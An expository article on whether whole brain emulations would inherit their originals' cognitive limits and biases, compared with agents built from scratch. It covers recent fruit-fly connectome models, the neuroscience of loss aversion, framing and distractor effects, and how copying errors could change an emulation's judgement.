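# Cognitive limits of whole brain emulations and of artificial agents built from scratch

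## Emulated brains, agents built from scratch, and what counts as a cognitive limit

A whole brain emulation, also called an "upload" or "em", is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of one particular brain, and therefore its behaviour. The biological person whose brain it copies is called its original. Nobody has built an emulation of a human being. An agent built from scratch, called "de novo" in much of the literature, is an artificial agent whose design copies no brain. Examples include a chess program and, with some reservations, the language model behind a chatbot.

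People forget things, can hold only a little in mind at once, and make predictable errors of judgement. An emulation might inherit all these limits from the person it copies, while an agent built from scratch might avoid them or have different ones. Researchers can test artificial agents today, but every claim about a human emulation is a prediction based on living brains, models of animal brains and estimates of the computing power required.

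### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A Commodore 64 emulator, for example, recreates the instruction set and timing of that 1980s home computer so that a modern machine can run its software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the idea to brains, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) based its definitions on that roadmap. In the 2025 report, a simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

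Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

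Sandberg and Bostrom also put the difference in symbols. Let a system have a state x(t), which changes under a rule f that takes in inputs I, and let a second rule g turn the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and rules F and G simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if F is also the same as the system's rule f, up to a relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes models whose outputs match only because of a clever choice of G.

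Taken strictly, this test would probably rule out every model of a brain. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so small initial differences may grow until the model no longer behaves like the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's error has to stay below the noise already present in the brain. The emulation would then do something the original might have done. Because it would not repeat its original's every choice, the most one could expect of inherited biases is that the emulation would err in the same direction about as often.

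Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. They assume that below some intermediate level, finer detail stops mattering to the larger behaviour, much as a programmer can ignore the electric currents in a chip and think only about its logic operations. They call this scale separation, and they accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without it. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants expected the cut-off to lie somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks ion channels, metabolites and neurotransmitters. Zanichelli and colleagues list the level of detail required among the field's central unresolved questions.

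Fidelity is the degree to which an emulation reproduces the original brain's structure and dynamics. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy from whether it counts as an emulation. To count as a "minimal brain emulation", a model must meet requirements for features such as the accuracy of its wiring, the variety of its cell types and the capacity of its connections to change. A model could meet these requirements and still predict the living brain poorly. They also reserve the term "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the neurons.

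Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap sets out what success would look like at each stage.

| Level | Name | What success means |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A map of the brain's low-level components that combines the scan and the parts list |
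| 3 | Functional brain emulation | The model produces basic activity typical of the species, such as a sleeping or waking state |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The model shows the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn, without being anyone in particular |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | The model's activity resembles one particular brain more than any other, and most of that brain's memories and skills survive |
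| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The model can fill a human role such as a job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell it from the original |
| 6b | Mind emulation | The model has subjective experiences of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The model counts as a continuation of the original person |

The step from level 4 to level 5 is the most important one for questions about bias. A level 4 emulation should show the errors common to human beings, since it has the full range of human behaviour. Reproducing one person's quirks of judgement would require level 5. Whether an emulation would be conscious (level 6b) is a separate question from how well it would reason.

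The builders of a brain emulation would not need to understand the mind they were copying. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that, in principle, the builders need only a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. In practice, they would need some theory to know which data to collect, but they could succeed without knowing which circuits produce good or bad judgement.

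### How far the work on animals has come

Researchers have the wiring and some pieces of level 3 for a worm and a fly. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models in which simulated neurons move a simulated body and receive sensory feedback from the movement, producing some basic behaviours. But recordings have captured only about half of the worm's neurons at once.

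The fruit fly has drawn more attention. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium released the connectome (the full map of neurons and their connections) of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a running model the same year. Each model neuron accumulates incoming current, leaks some of it away, fires when it reaches a threshold and resets. When the experimenter switches on the sugar-sensing cells, activity spreads through the network to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as a real fly does when it touches something sweet. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?*, a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu's team could check agreed with experiment. The predictions concern only feeding and the cleaning of the antennae, so this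 figure doesn't measure how much of a fly the model captures.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that now employs Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. The company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, but its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something much more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's body, which has 87 joints. The program feeds sensory events in the virtual world to the matching neurons, updates the brain model, and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body. A real fly has more than a thousand of these; Eon uses two for steering, one for forward speed and a handful of others. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons turns or speeds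 up the body. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then move the legs, and the cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds. The model also includes the visual system, but Eon Systems calls its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affects what the fly does.

Outside researchers object mainly to how the work is divided between the body model and the connectome. The Carboncopies Foundation argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model produces the walking and the connectome only switches the model's routines on and off. The foundation says that in such a constrained set-up, a random signal or another animal's brain could also produce fly-like behaviour.

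Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tried something very close to that in *The digital sphinx*. They built a network from the worm's wiring and trained a second network to translate its activity into commands for a fly's legs. The hybrid walked, moving its joints realistically and coordinating its six legs, even though a fly has more leg motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total. So lifelike movement is weak evidence that the underlying brain model is right. The evidence would be stronger if the model correctly predicted responses to stimuli that the modellers had not used in tuning, correctly predicted the effects of silencing particular cells, and had internal activity that matched a living fly's.

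According to *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* in Mindplex Magazine, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, an adviser to Eon, had told the company not to say it had "uploaded a fly" without very good evidence. By mid-October 2026 Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper on the demonstration. The demonstration shows that a connectome-based model can run in a loop with a body, and that a few of the fly's pathways from sensation to action still work when its neurons are modelled crudely. It doesn't show whether the model works as the fly's brain does, and the model contains no particular fly's memories.

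The Eon model left out the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. This omission matters because much of the control of the body runs through local loops. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which presented an earlier map joining brain and cord, had shown that motor neurons respond chiefly to sensory neurons in the same part of the body. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and cord, covering about 166,700 neurons, and called it the largest brain map to date.

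Within days, hobbyists were using the new map to play *Doom* and trade cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Some train a flexible controller on top of the connectome, so the connectome itself contributes very little. More serious attempts have followed as preprints. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) tackles the harder problem of producing behavior from the wiring without training. According to the subtitle of *The cyborg fly* (2026), reflexes survive engineered actuators, but coordination needs stand-ins.

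Nobody yet has a full connectome of a mouse, which has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece that researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, some 0.2% of the brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, expected mapping the whole mouse brain to take up to 17 years, with $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone. Asimov Press, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, now estimates about five years and $100 million, a projection based on better microscopy and automated tracing that no one has yet applied to a whole mouse brain. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In the human brain, the largest comparable sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people have fully proofread only 104 of its neurons.

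### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

A connectome records which neurons connect to which, and at how many points. It leaves out how strong the signal is at each contact, how long it takes, and how readily the receiving cell fires. Shiu's team filled these gaps with very simple assumptions. They gave every neuron the same threshold and time constants, and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the entire brain. Mineault explains that the team found this constant by trial and error.

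The map also omits the rules by which learning changes connections, and it omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how a whole circuit responds. Decades ago, the neuroscientist Eve Marder showed in a small cluster of lobster neurons that one fixed circuit can produce quite different behaviour depending on which of these chemicals is present. Two flies with identical wiring, one hungry and one full, would respond differently to the same drop of sugar. Eon Systems acknowledges that its model largely lacks internal states, learning and hormones.

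Knowing a brain's wiring does narrow the possibilities a great deal. In a 2024 study of the fly's visual system, Lappalainen and colleagues held the measured connections fixed and tuned the unknown parameters until the network could detect motion. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, the model predicted the activity of real neurons that were not used in the tuning, and its predictions agreed with about 25 earlier studies.

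It is doubtful how far this carries over to people. Fly brains vary little between flies, and Mineault points out that wiring drives their function, whereas learning drives much of the function of mammalian cortex. A person's habits of reasoning are presumably largely learned, so they would depend heavily on the connection strengths that the map leaves out. Recording activity in a living brain could help supply those strengths, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Modellers would therefore have to infer function from structure. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, and a level 5 emulation would require it for one particular person.

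### Agents built from scratch

Some artificial agents follow a decision rule written by a programmer. The rule might be to list the available options, assign a probability and a value to each option's possible outcomes, and choose the option with the highest expected value. Such an agent has only the human habits of judgement that its programmer puts in, for instance through the probabilities. It is limited mostly by the size of the problem, because outside small, tidy problems there are soon too many possible outcomes for any computer to handle.

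A self-play agent learns a task by playing against itself. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017, started with the rules of chess, shogi and Go and improved by playing itself millions of times. People chose the games, the reward and the learning method, but the training used no records of human play, so if AlphaZero misjudges a position, it did not copy the mistake from a human player.

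Language models fit the label "built from scratch" less well. A language model is an artificial neural network that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further, often using people's ratings of its answers. It is built from scratch in that its design copies no brain and its training typically starts from random numbers. But people wrote most of the text it learns from. A network can predict human writing better if it picks up the patterns of human reasoning, including the mistakes, and researchers have found human-like biases in these models. The diary-trained model shows how far this can go, since it reproduces a great deal of the writer without copying any of the writer's brain. A bias in a language model is therefore poor evidence that artificial agents in general must have it, because the model may have learned it from people.

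### Bounds, biases, ignorance and unusual goals

A cognitive bound is a limit on how much a mind can store, process or learn, or on how fast it can do so. For example, few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of rationality. Random errors are not biases, because they do not lean in any direction. The standard has to be stated because people disagree about what rationality requires, and a choice may violate one standard while meeting another.

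The best-known example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A different group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die; under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option.

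Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a reasonable person could prefer either the certainty or the gamble. The relevant standard is that a choice should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions a person reads. Here, the share choosing certainty was 50 percentage points lower when the outcomes were described as deaths rather than as lives saved. Psychologists call this the framing effect. Treating it as an inconsistency assumes that the two descriptions are equivalent. A reader who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" faces a different problem in each version, and can answer them differently without being inconsistent.

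If the descriptions are equivalent, a bound does not obviously explain the result, because anyone who can subtract 400 from 600 can see that they match. But some biases may come from shortcuts that save limited time and memory, and those biases would result indirectly from a bound.

Ignorance, in the sense of lacking information, does not explain it either, because both groups had the same numbers. A doctor who misses a disease she has never heard of may be reasoning well from what she knows, and a textbook would correct her mistake, but a textbook on epidemics would not help the students.

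An unusual goal is not a cognitive limit. Someone who cared only about the chance of saving everybody would gamble in both versions of the problem. Most people might find this reckless, but it is consistent. Similarly, a chess program that passes up a quick win because its builder rewarded it for long games has made no mistake. More memory, more information or a rewording of the problem would not change its choice.

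## Whether a faithful emulation inherits its original's biases

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, ask whose brain should go first, and they take it for granted that an emulation indistinguishable from its original would inherit that person's traits. If that is right, it would inherit the biases too. The reasoning behind the assumption is short:

1. A person's biases arise from the way their brain processes information.
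2. A faithful emulation reproduces that processing.
3. So a faithful emulation reproduces the biases.

The conclusion follows if "arise from" means that the brain's processing and the information it receives are enough to produce the bias. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a bias is a tendency in the outputs g(x) over many choices. A model with the same state x, the same rules f and g, and the same inputs has the same tendency in its outputs.

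Read strictly, the second step is true by definition, since a model that failed to reproduce the processing would not be faithful. It is less certain how much of the processing a real copy would capture. The reasoning also applies to traits that people would be glad to lose. A faithful copy of a forgetful brain would forget things, so its builders would have to add the "perfect, infallible memory" that Feygin and colleagues expect an uploaded mind to have.

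Something in the brain must produce people's choices, including biased ones. Neuroscience can show whether a bias comes from the brain's wiring, its chemistry, its learning rules, or the way a circuit combines signals from moment to moment. The source of the bias determines how detailed an emulation must be to inherit it.

### Wiring and individual quirks in flies

The clearest case of a behavioural quirk with a known cause in the brain's wiring comes from fruit flies. In 2020 Gerit Linneweber and colleagues put flies with clipped wings on a platform between two black stripes that they could see but not reach. Some flies walked straight back and forth between the stripes, while others wandered. Each fly tended to keep its style in repeat tests, and the differences were not heritable.

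The team traced them to visual cells called dorsal cluster neurons. These cells branch differently on the left and right sides of the brain, and chance events in development make the size of the difference vary from fly to fly. Flies with more asymmetric wiring headed more accurately for the stripes. When the experimenters silenced the cells, anatomy no longer predicted behaviour, and when they induced asymmetry, the flies' orientation improved. These results make the link unlikely to be a coincidence.

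Walking crookedly towards a stripe is not a cognitive bias, because it violates no standard of rationality, but it shows that an individual's habits can come from accidents of wiring that neither its genes nor its upbringing would reveal. Such accidents are fairly common. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* reports that one of more than 6,000 fly brains imaged had two DPM neurons in one hemisphere instead of the usual one. These neurons supply serotonin to part of the fly's learning centre. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* describes another group of neurons that connect to a structure on just the right side of the brain in about 95% of ordinary flies, and on both sides in the other 5%.

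A scan of the individual brain could capture peculiarities like these, since they are visible under a microscope, but a model assembled from several brains, or from a typical one, would miss them. If some human biases have a similar origin, those biases should be among the easiest for an emulation to inherit. Nobody has yet traced a human bias to particular connections in this way.

### Loss aversion and the amygdala

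Loss aversion is a greater sensitivity to losses than to gains of the same size. Researchers often measure it with coin-flip gambles. Suppose a person wins an amount G on heads and loses an amount L on tails, and weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains. To that person the gamble is worth

½G − ½λL.

Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) turns down a fair coin flip that wins $30 or loses $20, because they value it at 15 − 20 = −5. Someone who weighs them equally (λ = 1) values it at 15 − 10 = 5 and accepts. Whether refusing is a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. A person who keeps refusing such gambles gives up money on average, but they may simply mind losing.

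In 2010 Benedetto De Martino and colleagues offered gambles with possible gains and losses to two people in whom Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited illness, had damaged the amygdala on both sides of the brain. The amygdala is involved in fear and other emotional responses. The two patients showed far less loss aversion than healthy people of similar background, but according to *Deciding for Future Selves Reduces Loss Aversion*, they still responded normally to the size of the rewards. The damage seems to have removed the extra weight on losses without impairing the rest of their valuation.

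Two patients are a very small sample, and brain imaging results are less clear. Canessa and Motterlini (2013), in *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion*, point to a conflict with a 2007 scanning experiment by Sabrina Tom and colleagues. In that experiment, activity in reward areas rose with the possible gain and fell with the possible loss. In one of these areas, the ventral striatum, activity fell more steeply for losses, relative to its rise for gains, in more loss-averse people. The amygdala was not involved. But Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues later found that when people deliberately regulated their emotions, both their loss aversion and their amygdala's response to losses fell.

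Perhaps the amygdala contributes to loss aversion only when a person's emotions are aroused. In *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals*, amygdala activity tracked the size of a possible loss only when participants had seen an emotional face before the gamble. However, the strength of this response did not predict how much the emotional faces changed a participant's loss aversion, so the experiment only partly supports the idea.

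The amygdala also looked like a plausible source of the framing effect seen in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, because two scanning studies had found that its activity varied with the effect. *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* (Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues, 2010) tested this on two patients whose amygdalae had been damaged since early in life by Urbach-Wiethe disease. They had an intact framing effect, although they gambled more than healthy people overall. Talmi and colleagues suggest that the amygdala may contribute to decisions without causing the framing effect, or that the disease is not a reliable test of what the amygdala does. Other parts of the patients' brains may have compensated for the early damage. If so, the same doubt applies to De Martino's result.

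An emulation could inherit one of its original's biases without another, even if the two look like one tendency. A copy that reproduced the cortex well and the amygdala badly, for example, might show a normal framing effect but abnormal loss aversion. The evidence is too thin to predict this with any confidence, but it is a reason not to treat "human bias" as a single property that an emulation either has or lacks.

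### Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones

Some biases develop over time, as a person learns from what happens. In a typical experiment on this, a participant chooses many times between two symbols, each of which pays off with a hidden probability. Modellers suppose that the participant keeps a running estimate V of what a symbol is worth. When the symbol pays r, the participant compares the payment with the estimate. The difference, δ = r − V, is called the prediction error, and the estimate moves part of the way towards the new result:

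V becomes V + α⁺δ if δ is positive,
V becomes V + α⁻δ if δ is negative.

The learning rates α⁺ and α⁻ set how far the estimate moves after good and bad surprises. In a 2022 review, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, Stefano Palminteri and Maël Lebreton gathered experiments in which α⁺ tended to be larger than α⁻ for the option a participant had chosen. When the experimenter also revealed what the rejected option would have produced, participants learned more from its bad results than from its good ones, so both tendencies favored the choice they had already made.

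An example with invented rates gives an idea of the consequences. Suppose a symbol pays 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so its true average is 0.5, and suppose α⁺ is 0.3 and α⁻ is 0.1. The estimate settles, on average, where the upward and downward pulls balance:

0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.1 × V,

which gives V = 0.75. The learner has seen every payment and still overrates the symbol by half. More experience will not help, because the error comes from how the learner uses the experience.

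The fitted learning rates need some caution because people also tend to repeat their previous choices regardless of the outcome. This can produce similar data, so part of the apparent asymmetry may be plain repetition. The rates are also quantities in a model of behaviour, and nobody has measured them in a person's synapses. A plausible mechanism is that dopamine neurons fire more when a reward beats expectations and less when it falls short, and a circuit might adjust its connections unequally in response. If the bias arises this way, a map of the connections would record the estimates a person had built up so far, but not the rule that made them too high.

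### When a third option changes a choice between two

Suppose a restaurant customer prefers white wine to red. Hearing that there is also rosé, which they don't want, should not make them switch to red. Summerfield and Dumbalska, in *How does value distract?*, use this example to introduce decoy effects, in which an option that nobody wants changes the choice between two others. Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, describe three classic versions. In one, a shopper is choosing between a cheap, simple product and an expensive, luxurious one when a third appears that costs as much as the simple one but is worse. The third product gives the shopper no reason to change their mind about the other two, but people's choices often shift.

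A popular explanation starts with divisive normalization, a computation that neuroscientists have found in many parts of the sensory system. A neuron's response to one thing is divided by the combined strength of everything present. Neurons can fire only so fast, and dividing by the total lets the same cells tell dim lights apart in a dark room and bright lights apart in sunshine. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, reported something similar for value. They recorded from neurons in monkey parietal cortex that respond to the reward for looking at a particular target, and found that the response depended on what the other targets were worth.

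A simple version of the rule is

response to an option = 100V / (1 + sum of all the values),

where V is the value of that option. Take two options worth 10 and 8. The sum is 18, so the responses are 1000/19 = 52.6 and 800/19 = 42.1, a gap of 10.5. Now add a third option worth 7. The denominator grows to 26, the responses to the first two fall to 38.5 and 30.8, and the gap shrinks to 7.7.

The better option still has the stronger response, so a brain without noise would still choose it. But neurons are noisy. If each response varies independently with a standard deviation of 10, the difference between two responses has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14.1. With two options, the gap is 10.5/14.1 = 0.74 standard deviations, and the better option has the stronger response in about 77% of comparisons. Adding the third option, which is worse than both, narrows the gap to 0.54 standard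 deviations and lowers the figure to about 71%.

In *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013) looked for this pattern in behaviour. People chose among three snack foods, and monkeys among three options with different rewards. In both species, the more valuable the third option was, the less reliably they picked the better of the other two. The finding became influential because it appeared to connect a failure of rationality directly to a standard computation in neural circuits.

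Sebastian Gluth and colleagues then tried to repeat the human experiment. They registered their plans in advance, consulted the original team to make sure they were using the same code, and tested more than 100 people. The value of the third option had no effect on how accurately participants chose between the other two. A comparable data set from another laboratory showed no effect either. Summerfield and Dumbalska report that Gluth's team also found a weakness in one of the original analyses that may have inflated the chance of a positive result.

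Their participants did respond more slowly when the third option was more valuable. Eye tracking showed that valuable distractors held their gaze for longer, which may explain the delay. Gluth had earlier found, in *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making*, that the participants whose gaze strayed most towards high-value items also made the worst decisions. On this account, the poor decisions result from where people look, and the way neurons scale value need not be involved. Summerfield and Dumbalska point out that this would not explain the behaviour of the monkeys, which responded about ten times faster than the humans and showed an even larger distractor effect. The failed replication did not challenge the monkey data.

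Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2020) defended the theory in *Divisive normalization does influence decisions with multiple alternatives*, a reply to Gluth's team. Two of the three had co-authored the original experiment, so the reply is not independent confirmation. Others have tried to reconcile the results. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* proposes that a valuable distractor has two opposite effects, one that makes choices less accurate and one that makes them more accurate. If each effect dominates for different combinations of options, an average over all of them could easily show no effect.

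Some causal evidence supports that view. In *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making*, magnetic pulses to a region of the parietal cortex weakened the harmful effect. But *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* reports that divisive normalization poorly describes the values people learn from experience, and that evidence for it in the brain's main valuation areas is scant. A 2025 paper, *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, still found no settled explanation, and reports that some distractor effects failed to replicate while others changed direction when researchers reanalysed the data.

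Divisive normalization is well established in sensory processing, but the claim that it makes human choices irrational remains unproven. The distractor effect may come from normalization or from where people direct their gaze. A faithful emulation would inherit it in either case, in whatever form people have it, because attention is also a product of the brain. The emulation needs the right circuit and the right amount of noise if normalization is responsible. If gaze is responsible, it needs realistic eyes and something to look at, and the effect might weaken or vanish if the options reached it some other way.

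The noise matters more than one might expect. The table uses the formula above to show how often the better option has the higher response at different noise levels, with the options still worth 10 and 8.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Two options only | With a third option worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64.5% | 60.7% |
| 10 | 77.2% | 70.7% |
| 5 | 93.2% | 86.2% |
| 2.5 | 99.9% | 98.5% |

Halving the noise from 10 to 5 makes the chooser much more accurate but slightly more susceptible to the distractor, which causes a drop of 7 percentage points instead of 6.5. Halving the noise again nearly eliminates the distractor's effect. An emulation with perfect wiring and the right formula in every circuit could therefore show either more or less bias than its original because its neurons were less noisy than the original's.

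### Biases that depend on the body and the surroundings

The inheritance argument assumes that the emulation receives the same inputs as its original, and many of those inputs come from the body. *Thirst-dependent Risk Preferences in Monkeys Identify a Primitive Form of Wealth* (Yamada, Tymula and colleagues, 2013) reports that monkeys' willingness to take risks depended on how thirsty they were. An emulation has no blood whose saltiness could signal thirst. Its builders would have to decide what signals its model of the brain receives about water, food, temperature and hormones, and their choice could affect how it gambles. If it always received the signals of a person who had just eaten and drunk, it might choose as its original would after a meal.

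Recent events matter too, even when the amount of money at stake does not change. In *The Effect of Wealth Shocks on Loss Aversion*, participants in two conditions went through the same sequence of sudden gains and losses, but in one condition they believed that their own decisions had caused the changes. These participants were more loss-averse than the others after a loss, but not after a gain. An emulation's inherited biases are therefore better described as dispositions, such as becoming more cautious after a loss that feels like one's own fault. How often the resulting bias appeared would depend on the emulation's experiences.

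In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues make a broader version of this point. They criticise the use of computer-generated "virtual humans" to learn about real people and do not discuss scanned brains, but their argument applies to those too. It is based on embodied cognition, the view that a mind cannot be separated from the body's interactions with its environment. One of their examples is a judge, who reaches a verdict with the help of written laws, precedents, courtroom customs and other people with defined roles. In their view, these supports help make the judgement possible, and the judge's brain does not produce the verdict alone.

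Decades of legal training change a judge's brain, and a faithful emulation would include those changes, along with any prejudices that came with the training. It would not include the lawyers who object or the higher court that reverses mistakes, so it might judge worse than its original did at work. But the original would also judge worse without them. A fair comparison would place both in the same surroundings, and there the argument that the emulation inherits its original's biases still holds.

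The objection is stronger as a practical prediction. Nobody would run an emulation in exactly its original's circumstances. It might work alone, among other emulations, or in an institution designed for it. In such settings, some biases would fade because nothing would trigger them, and others might appear that the original never had occasion to show. Similarly, someone who is never tempted to gamble at home may be reckless in a casino without any change to their brain.

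### Imperfect copies

A real emulation would fall short of its original in ways unrelated to its surroundings. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, assume that emulation will work and ask what its builders would have to compromise on. They define fidelity as how well the model's behaviour matches that of the original person, or of typical brains. Almost every improvement in fidelity has a drawback. Halving the time step, for example, usually makes the simulation more accurate but doubles the computation.

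Errors can start with the scan. Software that reconstructs neurons from microscope images sometimes misses synapses, as human proofreading suggests it did in a fly larva's brain. Linssen and Koene observe that if memories depend on synaptic connections, missing synapses could erase or distort them, leaving the emulation with a form of amnesia. The damage from a given error rate would depend on where the errors fall and how widely the brain spreads each memory. A few synapses missed at random might only add noise, but regularly missing one kind of synapse could change the balance of a whole circuit.

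The normalization formula can illustrate how a copying error might remove a bias and leave something worse. Suppose certain inhibitory connections perform the division in the original brain, and the scan misses them. Each neuron in the emulation then responds at ten times the value of its option, up to a maximum of 100. Options worth 10 and 8 produce responses of 100 and 80 regardless of the other options, so the distractor effect is gone. But options worth 50 and 40 both drive their neurons to the maximum, and the emulation cannot tell which is better. The original's neurons would have responded at 54.9 and 44.0. Glimcher (2022) argues that many inconsistencies in human choice are by-products of this kind of efficient coding, in which the brain gets as much information as it can from each nerve impulse because impulses use energy. If he is right, a copy that accidentally lost such an inconsistency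 would often lose some of the efficiency too.

A brain's chemistry is harder to copy than its wiring because ordinary microscope images do not show most of it. Linssen and Koene mention the enzyme COMT, which breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers have associated a common variant of its gene with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of places in the genome to scores on intelligence tests, each with a tiny effect. A builder could leave out any one of these differences without anyone noticing, but leaving out all of them might produce an emulation with the original's memories and different abilities.

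Errors in the rules of synaptic change may be the hardest to notice. A brain's activity over the next second depends mainly on its current connections, their strengths, and how each cell responds to its inputs. Its behavior next month also depends on how experience alters those connections. Some drugs interfere with forming new memories much more than with using old ones. A person who has taken a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, may hold a sensible conversation and remember little of it the next day.

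The learner from the symbol experiment had learning rates of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones, and had come to value a symbol that paid out half the time at 0.75. An emulation that copied this estimate exactly but swapped the two learning rates would at first value the symbol as its original did. After ten more trials, its estimate would have fallen to about 0.30 on average and be heading for 0.25, while the original's would still average 0.75. If the same error affected everything the emulation learned about its work, its friends and itself, a hopeful person would become gloomy within weeks or months, and could cite experiences to justify the change. If both rates were mistakenly set to 0.2, the estimate would drift towards the correct value of 0.5, and the emulation would lose the bias.

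Real synapses are more complicated than a model with two adjustable numbers, so an emulation can get them wrong in many more ways. To store a long-term memory, neurons must make new proteins, and the process also involves networks of signals inside the cell. Genes, hormones, stress and sleep can all affect it. Biologists have equations for how synapses change under particular patterns of stimulation in the laboratory, but do not know how well these equations describe a brain during ordinary activity. They cannot use high-resolution microscopy to observe the changes as they happen, because it destroys the tissue it images and so captures each synapse only once.

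A builder could avoid errors in the rules for changing connection strengths by omitting those rules. The result would be a frozen emulation, whose connection strengths never change. It would keep the biases already stored in its connections and acquire no new ones, but it also couldn't form lasting memories.

Linssen and Koene want builders to test an emulation on a wide range of skills and compare its performance with the original's. These tests could include biases. The tester would need to measure the person several times, because people give different answers on different days, and would usually have to do so before the scan, because the scanning methods now in prospect destroy the brain. Passing on the first day would show that the emulation's connections and momentary activity were about right. To check its learning, the tester would have to follow it for months, with no living original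 for comparison and no sure way to tell a faulty learning rule from an ordinary change of character.

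## Human limits of memory, speed and lifespan in an emulation

A faithful emulation would start out with the same cognitive limits and biases as the person it was copied from. But it would run on a computer, so its owner could speed it up, restore it to an earlier state or run many copies of it at once. Whether any of this would lift a limit depends on what causes that limit, and psychologists still disagree about the causes of some of the best-known human limits.

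### Working memory

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the span of immediate memory at about seven items. People can extend that span by silently repeating the items and by grouping them. For example, someone who recognizes "FBI" and "CIA" can remember the letters F, B, I, C, I, A as two items instead of six. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that prevented these strategies and estimated the limit at about four groups, or "chunks", with most young adults managing three to five.

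Working memory may be limited because it has only a few slots, and any item beyond those is lost. Or it may have a single resource that people spread over everything they are trying to remember, so each extra item makes the others vaguer. Experimenters test these ideas by showing people several coloured squares, hiding them, and asking for the colour of one on a continuous colour wheel. If people have three slots and see six squares, half of their answers should be guesses. If they share out a resource, their errors should instead grow gradually as squares are added. In the simplest version, the variance of the error is proportional to the number of squares, so someone with a standard deviation of 10 degrees for one square would have 20 degrees for four. Real answers show some of both patterns, and researchers still disagree about the explanation.

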